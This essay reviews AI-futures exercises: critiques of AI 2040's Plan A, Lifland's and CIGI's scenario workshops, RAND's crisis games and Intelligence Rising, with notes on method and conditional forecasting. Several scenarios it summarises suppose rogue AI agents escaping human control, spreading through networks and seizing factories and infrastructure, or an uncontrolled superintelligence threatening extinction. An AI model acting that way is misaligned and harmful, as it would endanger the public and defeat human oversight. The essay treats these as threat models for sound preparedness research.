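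The assumed starting date is another weakness. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. By that estimate, there is about an even chance that takeoff will be under way before the new president takes office. The team says it wants something like Plan A soon because nobody knows how much time is left, and that it used 2029 because a concrete story needs a specific date.

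### Whether any president would choose it

According to Mowshowitz, the loudest objection is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is no reason to accept the downsides of slowing down. Other critics doubt that the scenario is politically plausible. A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's announcement argued that it depends on the unstated assumption that American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's views by 2028. They would have to believe that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy is inseparable from relations with China. The reader wrote that most politicians treat the two as separate issues, and that Washington has turned its attention to Iran and Venezuela despite China's importance.

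A columnist in Semafor's *View* wrote that the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo answered that the plan was meant as careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped people with more political skill would turn it into something more compelling. On the Lawfare podcast, Kevin Frazier joked that it would be nice if everyone could assume their policy ideas would be realized. Kokotajlo agreed that the scenario makes this assumption, as a way to convey and test its recommendations. He also told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

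This fairly answers the charge that the plan is unlikely, since the team itself gives it low odds. It doesn't address how long the political will would have to last. Between the deal in 2029 and the restart in 2040, Americans would elect a president in 2032 and 2036, and either winner could withdraw. Alexander considers a collapse of the deal the biggest risk. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before Russia and the United States let the last one expire in 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

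Voters in other countries could also object to the plan. The software developer Kyle Corbitt could not imagine Canadians letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if the argument was that Canada was an easy target for the United States. Scenario scrutiny should catch this sort of problem, because the plan gives Canadian politicians an incentive to refuse. Mowshowitz does not think this part of the plan is especially hard, provided that Canada earns enough from it.

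Some critics compare the inspections themselves to a surveillance state. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replies that the rules resemble those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and buyers to register with the government, submit to inspections and keep their stock secure. The comparison works for these requirements but less well for software that would let either China or the United States halt the chips at any time, since no foreign government has that power over a pharmacy.

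In AI 2040, the international deal comes before any serious domestic regulation, but the team later wrote, in August 2026, that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and expand from there. Its tentative options included a temporary pause on improving frontier models and a rule that companies use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research. The team argued that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have fewer advanced models to copy. This route, which none of the five stories follows, starts as something like Plan C+ and is meant to end as Plan A. It requires less of a president in the first year.

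### A government takeover of the companies

The same reader who doubted the politics thought the scenario had left out the most likely response, a government takeover of the AI companies. If AI dominates an election and voters distrust the companies, a candidate can go further than every rival by promising to take them over. The reader pointed to the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over private industry, and to Prohibition as proof that American politics can produce drastic measures. The reader also doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands while it negotiated with China.

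The objection is partly mistaken, because in Plan B the companies do merge into a project under the president. But that takeover comes with sabotage and a coalition against China. In Plan A, dozens of companies in many countries reach the frontier, so the scenario has no president who both takes over the companies and makes a deal.

Such a future would test the team's assumptions about power. Chinese inspectors might find a single state-run project easier to watch than several private ones, but it would also give control of the technology to the person the team most fears could misuse it. The team's principles of open research and wide access suggest that it would oppose such a project, but they don't make one any less likely.

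### Those who want a stricter pause

Many who worry most about AI would prefer Plan S. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted that Plan A would work as written. He expects people who use AI to help them work on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. In his view, the best hope for Plan A is that it produces evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to Plan S.

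The team writes that Plan S might be better than Plan A, and concedes that a simple halt would be harder for inexperienced regulators to get wrong. Its main objection is that a halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade. Lifland estimates a roughly 35–40% risk, with wide error bars, that an international deal would dissolve or become largely ineffective within five years. If a deal fell apart after three years, Plan S would have given researchers time but much less knowledge than Plan A, under which steadily better AI systems would have helped them throughout.

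The weakness of this reply is that the companies would then resume the race with more capable systems than they had at the start. Which plan is better therefore depends on how long a deal would last and how much of alignment research today's methods can speed up. Soares and Lifland disagree about the second question at least as much as the first.

In the forum discussion of AI Futures Project's Plan A, one commenter argued that limits on data centres would fail if researchers discovered an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and proposed criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. Plan A would instead publish almost all research. One of its authors replied that restricting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if there were political will for them. Another participant warned that if only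 Washington and Beijing knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

Another proposal reverses Plan A's choice of what to restrict. It would sharply limit the supply of chips and tolerate slower progress in algorithms, which its proponent thought could gain 15 to 30 years. Nobody has yet written out this plan or Plan S at the length of Plan A. In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) asks people to write out the rival proposals in the same way, because a plan that nobody has worked through is more likely to contain hidden contradictions.

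## Two workshops: writing futures in stages and discussing futures for national security

AI 2027 took five people more than half a year of full-time work. A workshop lets people try a small part of that work in a few hours. In 2024, Eli Lifland and others hosted a workshop in which participants wrote their own futures, then said how their predictions would change if someone else's future started to come true. In March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa to discuss what AI might mean for national security, using futures that the organisers had written for them.

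### Five stages to superintelligence

Lifland's workshop had three sessions. In the first, each participant wrote a scenario that ran from the present to superintelligence in five stages. In the second, groups of three read, discussed and revised one another's scenarios. They asked what their median date for superintelligence would be if a colleague's scenario came true up to a given stage. They also asked how likely AI would then be to disempower humanity, and how likely a good future would be. The groups spent the third session on open discussion and further revision, and the day ended with feedback.

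The answers to these questions are conditional forecasts. The organisers took the idea partly from *AI Timelines*, a written debate in which Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil (2023) tried to find out why they disagreed so much about when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people can do remotely. Their medians were 13, 4 and 40 years away, respectively. Kokotajlo offered to write a scenario with a very early date so that the others could say which parts would change their minds most. Erdil agreed that he would expect advanced AI much sooner if an AI system trained on other types of video game became decent at a first-person shooter after about an hour of play.

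### How an estimate changes

Suppose Ben has written a scenario, and Ana and Carl are the other two members of his group. The scenario, the people and the numbers here are invented.

| What Ana and Carl imagine having seen | Ana's median for superintelligence | Carl's median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2034 | 2040 |
| Stage 1, 2027: AI agents finish month-long software projects alone | 2034 | 2040 |
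| Stage 2, 2028: AI does nearly all of one company's research, which speeds up fivefold | 2030 | 2031 |
| Stage 3, 2029: After an accident, the US and China limit large training runs | 2036 | 2032 |
| Stage 4, 2031: Inspectors discover a large secret project | 2033 | 2033 |
| Stage 5, 2032: The secret project builds superintelligence | Already here | Already here |

Ana's and Carl's forecasts start six years apart. Stage 1 changes nothing because both expected it. After stage 2 their forecasts are a year apart, so most of their original disagreement was about whether AI would soon automate research rather than what would follow if it did. Their forecasts diverge again at stage 3, because Ana thinks the limits would hold for years and Carl doesn't. The group can now discuss how inspectors would find a hidden data centre, which is more productive than arguing about 2034 and 2040.

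Answers to the other questions can change differently. After stage 4, Ana might expect superintelligence later than she did after stage 2 but think disempowerment is more likely, because she expects a secret project to neglect safety.

These estimates leave out how likely each reader thinks the stages are. Carl may give stage 2 only a 10% chance and still write 2031 beside it, so a group that records only the conditional dates could mistake him for someone who expects superintelligence soon. In the 2023 debate, Kokotajlo also asked what probabilities the others would give to the stages of his scenario.

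### What the organisers learned

Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey said the workshop had been a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the event had mostly helped by making people do something they already wanted to do. Six participants agreed to publish their scenarios, three of them anonymously. That is too few to show what the whole group believed, and the organisers did not summarise the estimates in their report on the workshop.

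Romeo Dean, who later co-wrote AI 2027, and a colleague ran a modified version for a student AI safety group. Participants read and discussed for two hours, then spent four hours alternating between silent writing and small-group discussion. The organisers dropped the estimates of superintelligence and doom and thought the workshop was better without them. They added forecasts of seven AI benchmarks, which were too many for the time available, and later said they would have used about three.

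By late 2024 the exercise had become shorter still. *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, a template for a session at a conference called The Curve, allows 35 minutes for the period up to the first AGI and 40 for what follows. It prompts the writer with questions, such as which company or country reaches AGI first, whether anyone steals the system, and what happens to people in the end. The later organisers left out conditional forecasts, the most unusual part of the original workshop, though their reasons may have had more to do with time than with whether the estimates were informative.

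The template tells people to give their best guess and not to entertain anyone. Kokotajlo had seen why this might be necessary at an earlier online workshop, which he recalled in *forecasts vs. fiction*, an interview with Jasmine Sun (2025). He and some others wrote dated timelines, but many people wrote short stories, such as a day in the life of a woman with an AI husband. He also said that working through events in order for an unpublished scenario made him realise that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly have a reason to demand safety regulation.

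Lifland told AXRP that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to be true but gives people specific hypotheses to examine. Dates also let people check a scenario later. In a comment added to *AI Timelines* a few years after the debate, Kokotajlo judged that events had roughly reached the fourth stage of his scenario, a few months behind schedule.

### Five futures for Canadian officials

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held the one-day Ottawa workshop with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

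CIGI sent out a background paper in advance. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report based partly on that paper, Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026) explain how they built the futures. They combined five possible paths for AI capability with two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers (many, two or one). This gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they chose five scenarios for 2030:

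| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who controls the leading systems | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but more reliable | Many companies and countries | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, and perhaps one breakthrough from AGI | Many companies and countries | People gradually lose their influence over decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Two or more companies or governments | War |
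| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | One company or government | Tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence | Nobody | Human extinction |

They favoured extreme futures because they thought governments neglected these futures. They left out futures in which AI stops at human level because they thought many fast copies of such a system would soon produce superintelligence. This excludes futures like AI 2040's Plan A, in which regulators hold AI at about the level of top experts for several years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota do, however, mention a ban that stops development below human level. They called controllable superintelligence highly unlikely by 2030 but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

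The three superintelligence scenarios begin with almost the same text. Hypercompetition and Hyperpower both assume that superintelligence is controlled, so they differ mainly in how many actors have one. In Rogue ASI, no one controls it. Officials can therefore compare three scenarios with very rapid progress, whereas GO-Science's second set has only one. But the shared text describes AI in 2030 and few of the events that led to it, so officials cannot see when a government might still have changed the result.

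### What the participants said

Each discussion produced lists of risks and policies. For AI Stall, participants concluded that the spread of existing AI would transform national security even without better models. For Precarious Precipice, they worried that people would forget how to do work they had handed over to machines. The group discussing Rogue ASI considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses but recognised that this would cause mass starvation.

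One version of Hypercompetition assumes that five private companies control superintelligences because governments either left them alone or failed to take them over. Several participants questioned this, saying governments would probably try to nationalise the companies once they understood the stakes. Someone writing their own scenario could have changed the story, but in Ottawa agreements on possible nationalisation became one of the policy recommendations instead.

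The organisers also had participants discuss two versions of Hyperpower, one with an American superintelligence and one with a Chinese one. Some thought the American version might solve every problem, while others replied that many problems persist because of a lack of political will. Participants thought the main risk of the American version was nuclear war, perhaps started by a rival trying to stop the United States before the gap grew too large. They identified no benefits in the Chinese version, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen".

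More than the country changed between the two versions, so this is not a controlled comparison. In the American version, participants assumed that a company's chief executive would have final control, while in the Chinese version they talked mostly about the state. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also do not say who took part in which discussion, so the difference may partly reflect who the participants were.

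### The recommendations

Cass-Beggs and da Mota mainly recommend that governments prepare now for every scenario, including one in which a company or state builds AGI or superintelligence within five years. They also list recommendations that participants raised, including international arms-control agreements, limits on AI in key military decisions, and safeguards against one faction gaining control of the most powerful systems. Another is to stop anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the global risk tolerable.

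Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide the detailed policies into two groups. "No regrets" policies, such as protecting whistleblowers, monitoring AI incidents and keeping copies of important knowledge offline, would help in most or all of the scenarios. "Necessary bets" matter most in particular scenarios. Planners would normally carry out the "no regrets" policies and only prepare the "necessary bets", but Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments may need to implement both as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly.

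This is hard when the bets conflict. One bet for AI Stall is to speed up adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while one for Precarious Precipice is an international limit on how much of society AI may automate, if one proves necessary. A government could prepare both laws but would eventually have to choose which to apply. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also call the cost of acting now "relatively modest" without estimating it, and they chose not to exclude policies that are politically unrealistic today.

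The main recommendation does not depend on the scenarios being likely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would justify preparing. That argument is reasonable, but it could have been made before the Ottawa workshop. They nevertheless present the need to prepare as the workshop's overarching finding. A policy paper from the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, has since cited the workshop as having reached that conclusion. Because the organisers had put superintelligence in three of the five scenarios, the discussions are not evidence about when it will arrive.

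### Comparing the two approaches

Who writes the futures affects what a workshop can discover. When participants write them, the results show what those people expect and which of their beliefs conflict, but leave out anything nobody in the room thought of, such as a treaty. Organisers who supply the futures can make officials consider events they would never have written down, but the officials then depend on the organisers' choices. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, also supplied the futures at its July 2026 workshop in Washington, described in *Planning for More Than One Future*. There, 46 leaders worked back from two very different futures to actions worth taking that year in either case.

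Neither workshop gave all its participants a shared opening like the one in AI 2027. Lifland's participants all started from the real present, and their scenarios diverged as soon as they began to write. But when Ana and Carl estimate what would follow stage 3 of Ben's scenario, their two forecasts share the first three stages as an opening. In Ottawa, participants shared a background paper and a set of finished worlds.

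The two workshops also record disagreement differently. Lifland's method produces a number from each reader at each stage, which shows where two people start to disagree even if they don't know why. The account of the Ottawa discussions uses phrases such as "some participants" and "multiple participants", with unattributed quotations and no votes. It preserves arguments that a number would leave out, but it doesn't show whether three people or twenty wanted a particular policy.

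A workshop run by the forecasting website Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) came between the two. Its roughly 20 participants answered conditional questions, such as how likely restrictions on computing power would be after a serious warning about AI. Five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers reported the median. If five people answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 90%, the median is 20%, and a reader couldn't tell that two of them thought the event likely. Publishing every answer anonymously would solve this.

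Another group could repeat Lifland's workshop quite closely, though with different stories, because the instructions, the template and some completed scenarios are public. The Ottawa scenarios are also public and free to reuse, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota did not publish an agenda or the exact questions for each discussion. They also revised the material after the workshop, so a new group would not be discussing exactly what the officials discussed. They now measure the stall from 2026 in the text but still measure it from 2025 in the tables of combinations.

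### Running a workshop

Organisers first need to agree on a question and define its terms. The template from The Curve defines AGI as AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task and is faster and cheaper. In Ottawa, the term meant roughly human-level ability at most or all relevant tasks. Two groups using these definitions could give different dates for AGI without disagreeing about anything. GO-Science's worksheet tells organisers to display the question prominently throughout the session, and is designed for use after an earlier workshop has identified the factors likely to shape the future.

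Participants who write need uninterrupted time, probably at least 75 minutes, since the template encourages organisers to allow longer. If they will discuss prepared futures instead, organisers can send these out beforehand, as CIGI did. Building a set of futures from scratch takes much longer. Policy Horizons Canada, the government foresight unit that facilitated two of the Ottawa groups, allows a day to a day and a half in its manual *Module 6*, with four rooms and a large screen in each so that groups can write as they talk.

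Discussions of future scenarios tend to drift back to the present. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council is a US body that has used scenarios to plan for changing fisheries. Its *Guidelines for Facilitators* suggests that people begin comments with a phrase such as "in this scenario in 2042, I could imagine that". When someone proposes a solution too early, the facilitator asks them to write it down for later. In an AI workshop, this would stop a group from debating whether to ban superintelligence before working out what a world with superintelligence would be like.

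Once the groups understand their futures, they can test policy assumptions against them. In an exercise from Policy Horizons Canada, the facilitator presents a list of commonly held assumptions from the start of the study, and each group checks whether they hold up in its scenario. An assumption that Canada can always buy access to the best American AI, for instance, might hold in AI Stall and fail in Hyperpower. If the organisers also want estimates, participants should write them down before discussing them, so that the most confident speaker doesn't sway everyone else's.

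GO-Science leaves 20 minutes at the end for everyone to compare the scenarios and say which one surprised them and which felt most comfortable. After the workshop, the organisers write the scenarios up as full narratives. If they change any assumptions while doing so, they should keep the version that participants used.

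## Crisis games that many groups start from the same situation

In a crisis game, the organisers write the opening and each group of players decides what to do next, whereas the Ottawa organisers supplied finished futures and the participants in Lifland's workshop wrote their own. RAND, an American research organisation, runs such games repeatedly with different people in a series called Infinite Potential. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations so far.

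RAND thinks the US government is unlikely to settle its policy on AGI in advance and will probably decide much of it during crises. Officials can still prepare by working out now what they would want to have ready. RAND's Rich Girven says the goal is preparedness, not prediction. When the first report appeared in October 2025, his team had played nine scenarios 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour game.

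If ten groups all ask for a hotline to Beijing, a real government might well want one too, unless something in the game led them all to the idea. A request from only one group may just reflect who was in that group.

### One game, step by step

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a scenario that RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. The 11 to 14 players form the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a security crisis. Each player represents the interests of one post but does not have to imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. Nobody needs to prepare, so RAND can easily repeat the game with many kinds of people.

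The game begins with an expert's briefing. It is late 2025 or early 2026, and a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The world is otherwise much as the players know it. The players question the expert, then discuss their goals, which of their staffs' options they prefer, and the possible consequences.

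The second turn takes place a week later. The attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories, and their motives are unknown. The players review their earlier advice and recommend what to do now. In some games, the facilitator also asks what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage, so players propose longer-term measures as well as immediate responses.

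A notetaker listens for the issues on which the players' decisions depend, the capabilities they want, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, they wish someone had written. The notes include needs that players only imply, so the notetaker has to interpret what they say. RAND analysts then compare the notes from all the games. For a later set of games about the economy, they used a standard template for the notes, combined the notes using an internal AI tool, and reviewed the results.

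RAND writes both turns in advance. One group may want to retaliate against China and another to ask China for help, but both learn a week later that rogue AI agents carried out the attack. Every group therefore starts the second turn from the same situation, but the players never see what their own advice would have led to.

### Seven reports and an uncertain number of games

The other scenarios in RAND's *Infinite Potential* follow the same pattern. In Two Moonshots (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then an American company says it has already built AGI and asks for government support. In Viral Uplift (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The report on Societal Warfare describes a Chinese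 influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI and ends in physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

Three larger reports combine games from several scenarios:

| Subject of the report | Scenarios | Games | Dates of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 1 | 6 | By October 2025 |
| Robot Insurgency | 1 | 4 | From spring 2025, over two months |
| Viral Uplift | 1 | 10 | By April 2026 |
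| Societal Warfare | 1 | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 |
| Europe | Several | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 |
| Economic and societal effects | 2 | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 |

The three larger reports may count some of the same games. RAND lists five loss-of-control scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one set in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal effects also uses Business and Civil Society, along with Economic Crisis, and its dates overlap with those of the loss-of-control games. The European Energy games may also be among the 17 that RAND ran in Europe or with European scenarios.

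The three reports cover 69 games in total, but there could be as few as 30 different ones. If RAND played every named scenario at least once, at most 22 of the 26 loss-of-control games can have used Business and Civil Society, so at least four do not appear in the economic report. That makes 26 + 4 = 30, and all the European games could be among them. If two of these reports reach the same conclusion, they may be describing the same discussions.

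### What the groups agreed on

For several of the ideas in Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues say in how many of the four games they came up:

| Idea | Games |
|---|---|
| Find out who carried out the attack | 4 |
| Find out whether more attacks are coming | 4 |
| Shut down selected machines and vulnerable infrastructure | 4 |
| Attack the rogue AI agents | 4 |
| Cooperate with other countries, including China, against the agents | 4 |
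| Have backups for essential systems such as finance, food and health care | 4 |
| Plan what to tell the public | 2 |
| Consider how shutdown switches would affect security and civil rights | 2 |
| Allow for the agents having compromised ordinary communications | 1 |

The idea in the last row may be the most important. If the agents control the telephone networks, officials will have trouble arranging shutdowns with companies or reaching Beijing, which all four groups wanted to do. The counts show how readily people think of an idea in a two-hour meeting, which is a poor guide to its importance.

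Players who agreed on what to find out still favoured very different policies depending on who was responsible. Those who suspected China wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to deter it around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They saw that the United States could hardly do all of this at the same time. They could agree on some measures that made sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. But in the two games that discussed the public, some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed.

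In Two Moonshots, players' advice depended on what they already believed about AGI. Those who thought that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even at some risk to stability between the United States and China. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Players in Viral Uplift similarly disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. A government can use these differences to decide which factual questions to investigate first.

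The economic games produced wider agreement. In nearly every one, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. They repeatedly worried that a few AI companies would become as powerful as governments. They also found no easy way to choose between fast adoption, which could cause unrest at home, and slow adoption, which could let China get ahead.

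*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes games that started from the same situation in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. Criminals were using FlowGPT, an AI model whose developer the government had publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In all three countries, players struggled to decide when to call this a national crisis and how to act against a company the state had funded. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model from a competitor appeared, and the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much.

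### Answers already in the briefing

The scenario probably produced some of this agreement. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, players had to decide what to do while the attacker's identity was uncertain, how to respond to the attack, and how to prevent more. In the scenario, the government was also considering a shutdown of digital systems. Attribution, further attacks and shutdowns then came up in all four games. Public messaging came up in two games and secure communications in one, though neither was among the listed decisions.

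The agreement about attacking the agents and cooperating with China is better evidence, because the decision listed for the second turn was only what new action to take. The options from the players' imaginary staffs could still have suggested an answer.

The Societal Warfare report has a clearer case of players largely repeating a premise. RAND writes that players found hostile propaganda works because its audience already distrusts the government and AI companies, but the scenario had described a campaign that exploited existing grievances. Similarly, notetakers who listen for missing capabilities and plans will tend to report them. They would write down much less from a group that thought existing laws and agencies were adequate.

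The facilitator's questions also influence what groups discuss. If the facilitator asks every group whether it could shut down the country's robots, every group will discuss that option. RAND's researchers also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its options between games, to sharpen the discussion. Such changes are sensible when the aim is to collect ideas, but they may have steered later groups towards whatever had interested earlier ones.

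According to Smith and colleagues' figures, the four games had 14, 13, 12 and 11 players, and 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or other organisations. RAND looked for players with an interest in AI policy or relevant experience, and found some of them through recommendations from its own experts and other invitees. The fourth group had 11 current or former officials and no analysts, so its agreement with the other three groups is more informative than their agreement with one another.

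A large number of players adds less evidence than it seems to, because people in a meeting influence each other. Viral Uplift had 119 participants but only ten discussions, which is a much smaller sample than 119 independent opinions.

### Intelligence Rising, where the other side can answer

All the players in Robot Insurgency advise the same president, so no player represents China when they propose cooperating with it. Intelligence Rising, a longer role-play, has a Chinese team that can refuse. The game grew out of Avin's survey of ways to explore AI futures. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

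Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent, and divides its research effort among the available technologies. It can keep its choices secret until the facilitator works out all the teams' results together, often with dice. Research leads towards "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

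The games diverge as soon as the first moves take effect, but many of them develop in similar ways. Teams steal one another's AI models and research secrets. Companies talk to governments about safety while neglecting it in their own work, and they side with their home governments. In quite a few games, the side that is behind attacks the leader to stop it from deploying its system. China seized Taiwan's chip factories in only around a third of the most recent games, and players used nuclear weapons in a few.

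International cooperation went much worse than the players of Robot Insurgency might have hoped. Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few sessions, and usually at least one party then secretly broke the agreement. The two games pose different problems, and cooperation is easier against a common enemy than in a race. Still, the willingness of four American committees to work with China is weak evidence that China would agree.

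Some of what recurs comes from the game's rules, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues list a relevant mechanic beside most of the patterns they found. They designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early, and then observed that governments usually react too late. Cyber power is both a resource and a way to win, so frequent hacking is to be expected. Elections every second turn make American policy less steady. The patterns may still be realistic, but the games can't be used to confirm assumptions that the designers put into them.

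Other results are harder to trace to the rules. Players on the Chinese government and Chinese company teams often sat together and planned jointly, although the organisers had presented them as separate teams. No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks well. The victory conditions may have encouraged them to take the risk. Knowing that the game was about to end may also have made them less cautious than people who would have to live with the outcome.

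The players' backgrounds limit what can be learned about China from the games. Most players came from Europe or North America and were more comfortable in Western roles. They tended to portray the Chinese government as predictable and careful about safety. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in an AI race, especially under an agreement protecting the autonomy of Western states. Their change of mind was based largely on how Westerners imagine China. The finding that American elections disrupt agreements when power passes from Democrats to Republicans has a similar weakness, because even American players had trouble switching between playing a president of one party and a president of the other.

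The record of the games is also incomplete, because the three facilitators filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also helped design the game, and they co-wrote the paper. A fourth co-author, who had not facilitated, asked each of them to list recurring patterns separately before they compared lists. This reduced their influence on one another, though they had already been exchanging lessons for years. They would like other teams to design and run similar games so that people can compare the results.

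### How to find out why groups agree

A better experiment would vary each possible cause separately. The organisers could write two versions of the Robot Insurgency briefing, one of which doesn't mention shutting down systems. They could recruit two kinds of players, officials and engineers, and two facilitators, one from RAND and one from elsewhere. Playing each of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations three times would take 24 games, fewer than RAND used for its report on loss of control.

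Twelve of the 24 games would use a briefing that mentions shutdowns and 12 would use one that doesn't, with the same mix of players and facilitators in each set. The briefing would be the most likely explanation for shutdowns coming up if they did so in 11 games of the first set and only 4 of the second, but not if they came up in 11 games of each. The organisers should randomly assign players of each kind to games and have them write down their first recommendations before anyone speaks. The people who read the notes should not know which briefing each group received.

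Four games are too few to show that nearly every group would raise an idea, even if the organisers didn't influence them. If half of all suitable groups would raise an idea, the chance that four randomly chosen groups all raise it is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. Smith and colleagues report many ideas from their four games, so a few could easily have come up every time by luck. With ten games, the chance for any one such idea falls to about 1 in 1,000.

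Smith and colleagues plan to change the conditions in future runs of Robot Insurgency. Players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or may face the same attack in a country that has already protected its infrastructure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, citing a classification of policy games, call this an "alternative conditions" game. The comparison will work only if RAND also keeps running the original version with similar players. Otherwise, a difference between the old and new results could come from the change in players rather than the change in conditions.

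Such a comparison could show whether quick attribution helps a committee reach a decision, but not whether the decision would limit the damage, because RAND writes the second turn before anyone plays. To test that, RAND would need rules for how the rogue agents respond to what players do, and the result would depend partly on those rules, as it does in Intelligence Rising.

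## What a shared opening makes comparable

The exercises described so far differ in what they hold constant. RAND presents every group of players with the same attack, both endings of AI 2027 come after the same two and a half years of events, and the UK government's scenarios share only evidence about the present.

| Exercise | What is shared | Where the futures part | Who chooses the continuation | What is measured |
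|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Evidence about AI in 2026 | No common point; the worlds of 2030 already differ | GO-Science and its experts | Scores from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties |
| Centre for Future Generations | Figures for 2024; one opening for each pair of endings | Between early 2027 and early 2030 | CFG's researchers, after expert comments | Size of training runs; RE-Bench scores |
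| AI 2027 | Events up to October 2027 | A committee's vote | The writers | Pace of real events against the story |
| AI 2040 | Events of 2027 and 2028 | A new president's policy in 2029 | The writers | Authors' estimates of each plan's results |
| Lifland's workshop | The real present, then the stages of a colleague's story | After any stage | Each participant | Dates of superintelligence; chances of disempowerment |
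| Ottawa workshop (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) | A background paper | No common point; the worlds of 2030 already differ | The organisers | No numbers; lists of risks and policies |
| RAND's games | A briefing for each turn | After each briefing | Players give advice; RAND writes the next turn | How many groups raise an idea |
| Intelligence Rising | Rules and starting positions | After the first moves | Players, facilitator and dice | Patterns that recur across games |

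In most of these exercises, the same people wrote the opening and everything after it, so a difference between two endings reflects what those people believe. Only in Lifland's workshop and the games do other people decide what happens next, and RAND takes back control at the start of the second turn in its game.

### The odds between two endings

Call the opening T and one of its endings B. The probability that both happen is

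P(T and B) = P(T) × P(B given T)

where P(B given T) is a conditional forecast, the chance of B once T has happened. In an invented example, T is a story in which companies automate their AI research by 2029, and a reader gives it a probability of 0.3. The reader thinks that governments would then agree on a slowdown with probability 0.6 and let the companies race with probability 0.4. The story that ends in a slowdown therefore has a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the one that ends in a race has 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

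The odds between the endings are 0.18 to 0.12, or 3 to 2, the same as 0.6 to 0.4. A more sceptical reader who gives the opening a probability of only 0.03 gets 0.018 and 0.012, which is still 3 to 2. Two people whose probabilities for the opening differ tenfold can therefore agree completely about what would follow it. The advantage of a shared opening is that a sceptic can discuss the endings without conceding that the opening is likely.

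The calculation requires mutually exclusive endings. The Government Office for Science expects that the world could move from one of its five scenarios to another, so it would make no sense to divide 100% probability among them.

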